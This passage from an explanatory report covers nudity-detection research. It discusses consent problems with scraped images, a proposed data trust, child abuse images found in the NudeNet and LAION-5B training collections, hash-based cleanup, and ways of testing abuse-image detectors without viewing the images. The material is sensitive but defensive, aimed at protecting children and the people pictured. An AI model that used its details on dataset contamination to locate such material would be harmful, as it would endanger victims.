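Using an existing classifier avoids downloading more pictures, but it doesn't help the people whose pictures are already in the training data. NudeNet's developer trained its classifier on a collection of more than 700,000 scraped images, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, and over 250 academic works have cited or used that collection. Reuse also keeps the classifier's faults. A researcher who wants to correct a bias against women, or test whether a detector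 misses darker-skinned people, needs new labelled pictures. Even a detector that compares pictures with phrases needs some nude pictures for testing.

The same team said of scraping in 2024 that "there is not a better solution right now" and asked researchers to do it more carefully. A year later they asked researchers to stop using nude pictures without consent, although the data trust was still only a proposal. A researcher who follows the later advice today can use an old classifier, recruit volunteers directly or wait. The NeurIPS attendee's notes also mention the option of working with a platform before starting. A platform can test a detector without releasing any pictures, but its users may not have agreed to that research either.

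### How a data trust might work

Cintaqia and colleagues want the trust to require "ongoing, informed consent", so a contributor could change her mind. They leave the details open. The trust could, for example, keep every picture on its own computers and run researchers' detectors there. The contributors, or people they elect, could decide which projects to accept. If a woman withdrew, the trust would delete one file instead of asking dozens of laboratories to find their copies.

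Withdrawal is harder after training, because deleting her picture doesn't change a detector already trained on it, and removing one picture's influence from a finished network is difficult. The trust could retrain its detectors at fixed intervals without the withdrawn pictures, or tell contributors at the start that deletion won't affect existing detectors.

The trust might not need a huge collection. OpenAI started its filter with a few hundred examples for each forbidden category, and Moustafa retrained a general network on fewer than 17,000 video frames. A few thousand volunteers could supply that many pictures. Redmiles's group already pays its study participants and includes members of affected communities as researchers and advisers, which could help with recruitment.

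However, volunteers would differ from the people whose pictures circulate online. Many of Qin, Hamilton and colleagues' interviewees removed identifying features before sharing. If contributors cropped out their faces but the harmless training pictures showed faces, a detector could learn that a face means a picture is harmless. It would then miss nude pictures that show the person's face, and these are often the most damaging to that person. Leu and colleagues found the opposite fault, in which women's faces raised the nudity score. The trust could reduce the problem by cropping the harmless pictures in the same way.

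A trust would also have to check that each contributor is an adult and is the person in the picture. Otherwise a man could submit pictures of his former partner. These checks would create a list of names linked to nude pictures, which would attract blackmailers. The trust would hold no abuse images, so developers of abuse detectors would still depend on the police and child protection organisations for testing.

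### Publishers and conferences

In October 2025 the team was reporting its findings to the websites that host the collections and to publishers, including IEEE and ACM, the two main professional bodies in computing. The team wanted the uncensored nudes and known abuse images removed from research archives. Neither IEEE nor ACM appears to have publicly announced what it did about the images.

For decades, engineers tested image software on "Lena", a cropped photograph of the model Lena Forsén from a 1972 issue of *Playboy*. In April 2024 the IEEE Computer Society stopped accepting new papers that contained it, citing her wishes. Forsén had posed for the magazine and the crop shows little more than her face and shoulder, so a rule against uncensored nudes of people nobody asked should be easier to justify. But Forsén is famous and could object, while a woman in a scraped picture has little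 reason to search engineering papers and may never learn that her picture is in one.

Existing conference checklists would catch few of these papers. According to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, the computational linguistics checklist asks researchers to justify their use of data, and one reason it accepts is that the data are in the public domain. A careless researcher could read this as covering any picture on the open web. The checklist also asks how researchers obtained consent from human participants, but someone who scraped pictures could answer that the study had no participants.

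The 2024 proposals go further and would have conferences require proof of ethics review, including a consent procedure or a formal waiver, when researchers collect new data from human participants. To cover nudity detection, the rule would have to state that the people in scraped pictures count as participants. Conferences could also ask whether papers contain or rely on real nude pictures, and send those that do to a reviewer who knows the subject.

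Two leading machine learning conferences have published the critics' papers. NeurIPS published the position paper, and ICML followed in 2026 with a paper by Qiwei, Santo and colleagues that cites the review. They ask researchers to enter this field only with safeguards for both the people in the pictures and themselves, and in partnership with experts on preventing sexual violence.

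## Child abuse images in the training sets

Researchers could ask adults for permission to use their nude pictures, but scraped collections also contain sexual images of children, which are illegal to possess in most countries. In October 2025 a charity that runs Canada's tip line for online child exploitation announced it had found such images in the collection used to train NudeNet, the detector that lists exposed body parts.

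### The NudeNet collection

The collection holds more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. Using image-matching software and manual review, the centre found nearly 680 pictures that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or other harmful and abusive material showing minors. More than 120 show known or identified victims, some of them Canadian or American. Nearly 70 focus on the genital or anal area of children who were, or appeared to be, prepubescent, and over 130 on that of older minors. Some pictures show sexual acts.

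The true number is probably higher, because the centre searched only for abuse material it already knew about. If a 16-year-old's selfie spread from a social network to NudeNet without anyone reporting it, the matching software would have nothing to match it with. But some of the 680 may be harmful without meeting the legal definition of CSAM.

Academic Torrents, a website for sharing research data, had offered the collection since June 2019. The centre sent it a removal notice, and the identified images were no longer available there when the centre published its findings. The removal didn't affect the copies that researchers had downloaded over more than six years. BitTorrent, which such sites use, normally makes each downloader's computer send pieces of the file to other people, so a researcher who downloaded the collection this way may have distributed illegal images as well as possessed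 them.

The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the collection, or used a classifier trained on it. It examined 50 of them and found that 13 had used the pictures and 29 had used the trained model. If the same shares held for all 250, about 65 would have used the pictures and 145 the model. These estimates are rough, because the centre doesn't explain how it chose the 50.

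Anyone who still has the NudeNet pictures probably has illegal images among them, and the simplest remedy is to delete the whole collection. Researchers who used only the trained model probably never held an abuse image, because the model contains no pictures, but their results still depend on a collection that included such images.

The abuse images make up about one in 1,000 of the pictures, so removing them and retraining the detector would probably change its accuracy very little.

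### LAION-5B

The centre had helped with a similar investigation two years earlier. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported abuse images in LAION-5B, the collection of links to captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. David Thiel was the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse.

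Thiel began after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had found a link in the collection whose Spanish caption seemed to describe child exploitation, according to a 404 Media story in the AI Incident Database. Champandard also noticed that someone had reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face in August 2022. A LAION engineer replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and the team had removed it anyway.

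Thiel used four methods:

- Thiel sent links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing tool. PhotoDNA accepts web addresses, so the researchers didn't have to open the pictures.
- Thiel compared exact hashes of the pictures with those of known abuse images.
- Thiel searched for the nearest neighbours of pictures, meaning those with the most similar embeddings.
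- Thiel ran classifiers to find likely abuse images that no list contained.

The last two methods can find material that nobody has reported, which the Canadian centre didn't look for in NudeNet's collection. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the researchers did not view abuse content. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the Canadian centre confirmed them where possible.

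The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media reported that the team found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The researchers called the validated number "a significant undercount".

LAION withdrew its collections at once and pointed out in its safety notice that they contain only links to pictures. But developers have to download the pictures to train a generator. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes Thiel's conclusion that anyone who had done so, even as late as 2023, possessed thousands of illegal images.

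### The cleaned re-release

In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries. LAION could check the old collection without opening any suspect link because it already had exact hashes of every picture. It had computed them in early 2023 so that users could tell if somebody had replaced the picture behind a link. LAION compared these with hashes from three sources:

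| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

These add up to 2,861 matches, but LAION counts 2,236 links, presumably because some links appeared on more than one list. It removed all 2,236, including the 1,008 that Stanford's partners had validated. LAION thinks most of the other links already no longer worked.

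LAION treats 2,236 as an upper limit and rejects claims that the collection contained many thousands of links to abuse images. But the figure is an upper limit only for links to material that LAION's partners knew about. It can't include unreported images or, because LAION used exact hashes, edited copies whose own hashes weren't on a list. The result depends a lot on which list is used, and the table shows that LAION would have found 18 links with the British charity's hashes alone.

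LAION also removed about 65 million links to pictures that scored above 0.95 on its unsafe scale and had suspicious keywords in their captions. Nearly all the matches had scored above 0.95. Anyone with the old version can delete whatever is missing from the new one, but a person looking for abuse images can't tell which of the millions of missing links lead to them. A second, stricter version omits about 176 million links.

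The 2,236 links found in LAION-5B are about one in 2.6 million of its 5.85 billion entries. The rate in NudeNet's collection is about 2,500 times higher. This comparison is rough because the two investigations used different methods, but a large difference makes sense because NudeNet's developer deliberately gathered sexual pictures. The Stanford team traced some of LAION's abuse images to mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, the same kinds of sources that NudeNet used.

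### Generators trained on the images

Abuse images in a training set have more serious consequences for an image generator than for a detector, because a generator can make new ones. Thiel didn't think the known images necessarily had a drastic effect on what Stable Diffusion could produce, because a generator that has learned about children and about sexual activity can combine the two. But Thiel thought the images probably had some influence, and was particularly concerned about repeated copies, which reinforce the likenesses of specific victims.

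If Thiel is right that a generator can combine what it learns from separate pictures of children and of adult sex, removing the abuse images doesn't make it safe. That supports Stability AI's decision to filter out sexual pictures in general. Its strict filter for Stable Diffusion 2 would also have excluded nearly all the abuse images that LAION later matched.

Stanford said generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Runway, which had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time of the dataset's re-release. People who had already downloaded the model can still use it.

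### Why researchers can't check a collection alone

A researcher who has scraped a few hundred thousand nude pictures can't simply look through them for children, because finding an illegal image means opening it, and the researcher often couldn't judge the person's age. If the researcher doesn't look, any illegal images stay on the university's computers and may reach the people who label the collection.

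Hash lists would solve part of the problem, but organisations restrict access to them. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs developers to the NCMEC team for electronic service providers and to an Internet Watch Foundation service for eligible small businesses and startups, categories that don't include university laboratories. LAION got its lists through partnerships and wants a common scheme that would make hashes available to researchers who collect data from the web.

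Checking addresses before downloading anything would be safer still, but the evidence suggests that lists of addresses catch little. Only one of LAION's matches came from a picture's address instead of its content. PhotoDNA can examine a picture at its address, which is more useful because a researcher can have the picture checked before downloading it.

Classifiers for unreported material are also limited because the researcher still needs a person with the authority to look at the pictures and decide. Google's Content Safety API, for example, ranks pictures by how urgently somebody should review them.

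Newer collections have the problem too. Known abuse images can stay online for a long time. LAION had gathered its links by 2022, and Stanford found that about 1,000 of them still led to known or likely abuse images in December 2023.

### Studying nudity and age separately

People who build detectors of abuse images have the same legal problem, because they need examples for training and testing. One solution is to train a program to recognise nudity from adult pornography and age from ordinary photographs of faces. The program then flags a picture if it finds both nudity and a child. In *Towards automatic detection of child pornography* (2014), Sae-Bae, Sun and colleagues combined a skin-colour filter with a classifier that estimated age from the face.

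In *Challenges and Limitations Concerning Automatic Child Pornography Classification*, Moser, Rybnicek and Haslinger tested nudity detection and age estimation separately in 2015 because possessing child abuse images is illegal. They used 60 pictures to test nudity detection and 40 faces to test age estimation, all from Google's image search. Their program estimated age from the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth, whose proportions change as the skull grows.

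The classifier was right about nudity in 84% of the pictures, but nudity was defined as exposing a certain amount of skin, and the classifier couldn't clearly separate pornography from holiday photographs. When it sorted faces into adolescent and adult, it got two thirds wrong, while random guessing would have got half wrong. In some pictures it failed to find a clearly visible face or mouth.

The test was very small, and face recognition has improved a great deal since 2015, but a method that needs a face still can't judge a picture without one. About 200 images in NudeNet's collection focus on a child's genital or anal area, and some of those may not show a face. Moser and colleagues proposed adding a way to estimate age from something other than the face.

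*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) presents a public set of ordinary pictures with captions, which researchers can use to test how well a program detects children. It is mainly for developers who want to keep children out of an image generator's training data.

Testing the halves separately does not show how well they work together on real abuse images, which may differ from adult pornography in more than the age of the people shown.

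### Testing on images that researchers never see

Researchers can also send their software to where the images are held. Ulges and Stahl did this in 2011 for *Automatic Detection of Child Pornography Using Color Visual Words*, working with police partners in a European project called FIVES. Software on police premises turned each of 20,000 abuse images held by the police into 2,000 visual-word counts, using the same kind of patches that Jansohn, Ulges and Breuel had used for pornographic video. Ulges and Stahl trained and tested their classifier on these counts and never had access to the pictures.

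They compared visual words with a skin detector like Jones and Rehg's. The table shows the equal error rates, measured where the shares of misses and false alarms are the same.

| Abuse images mixed with | Skin detector | Visual words |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer photographs from Flickr | 28.5% | 21.8% |
| Stock photographs | 26.3% | 11.2% |
| Pictures from popular websites | 32.3% | 13.8% |
| Adult pornography | 27.1% | 24.0% |
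| All of these | 38.1% | 21.5% |

Visual words separated adult pornography from the first three sets with error rates of 6% to 10%, so abuse images were clearly harder to recognise. The classifier had learned to associate abuse images with pale skin and dark, greyish backgrounds. These features came from how people had taken the pictures, and nothing in the program identified children, so it might fail on abuse images from another source. Ulges and Stahl partly tested this by keeping each series of pictures entirely in either the training or the test set, which raised the error rates by 0.3 to 4.9 percentage points.

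A detector with such error rates can help investigators choose which pictures to look at first, but it can't determine whether a picture is illegal. Suppose police seize 100,000 pictures, 1,000 of which show abuse. At the error rate for the mixed set, the detector would flag about 785 of the abuse images and 21,300 others. Officers could start with those roughly 22,000 pictures instead of all 100,000. The time saved matters because, as Ulges and Stahl note, prosecutors had abandoned cases when they couldn't analyse the material in time.

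In *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse*, a Polish team, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), used one model to estimate age and another to decide whether a picture is sexually explicit. They tested only the second model, on 7,688 pictures labelled by staff at a public hotline that receives reports of illegal content. The researchers ran their programs remotely on an isolated server and saw only totals.

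The best version was right 90.17% of the time. A program that labelled every picture explicit would have been right about 64% of the time, because that share of the pictures was explicit. The other 2,770 were also difficult to classify, since 1,206 of them contained nudity or mild erotica.

Gutfeter and colleagues trained the model first on pictures from other sources and then on the hotline's. Adding only adult pornography made the model less accurate on the hotline's pictures, while adding both pornography and ordinary photographs of people gave the best result. They suggest that adult pornography differs substantially from abuse images, which is evidence against relying on adult pictures alone.

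Remote testing makes mistakes hard to explain. Gutfeter and colleagues could examine the program's errors only in legal pictures, where beds, hands and people with food near their mouths misled it. They also couldn't check doubtful labels. Girls made up about 45% of the people marked in the pictures and boys only 3%, so the results are weak evidence of how well the program would recognise abuse of boys.

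### OpenAI's classifier

NCMEC let OpenAI use access-controlled images from past cases to train and test the CSAM classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI also published a model card describing how the classifier works and performs, which is rare for this kind of tool. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

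OpenAI's test measured a whole detector's final classification, which the tests of skin-colour methods on dark skin did not, and it found the error that leaves a child unprotected. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that US racial categories don't measure skin tone. They expect other companies' classifiers to have similar gaps, but those companies publish no model cards, so outsiders can't compare them.

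OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations whose applications it approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that these organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free tool, Coop, does both. A laboratory that wants to check a scraped collection would have to meet the same condition.

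### Recommendations and replies

The Canadian centre made four recommendations after its work on NudeNet:

- People who distribute or use training collections should take steps to keep abuse images out, for example by working with organisations that can verify pictures.
- Distributors of collections and models should give users a way to report illegal content.
- Ethics boards should ask where the data comes from and require reasonable steps to exclude abuse images and protect children's privacy.
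- Governments should regulate how people develop and use AI.

LAION's experience supports the first recommendation. It filtered its collection for abuse images before release, but later concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough and that collectors should also use hashes from expert organisations. Hash lists would not remove unreported images, so a developer of a nudity detector would still do better to avoid sources that don't check the age of the people shown. The second recommendation depends on someone answering the reports, and the LAION engineer took about seven months to reply to the one on Hugging Face.

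Academic Torrents acted on the centre's notice, but the centre's announcement includes no reply from NudeNet's developer or the researchers who used the collection. After the Stanford investigation, Hugging Face said it regularly works with regulators and child safety groups to remove abusive material, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*.

LAION thanked Thiel for the investigation but objected to learning of the results from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication. It argued that Stanford had known of the links for weeks or months, and that an earlier warning would have let it withdraw the collection sooner. Stanford had reported the links to NCMEC and the Canadian centre, which could work to get the pictures themselves taken offline.
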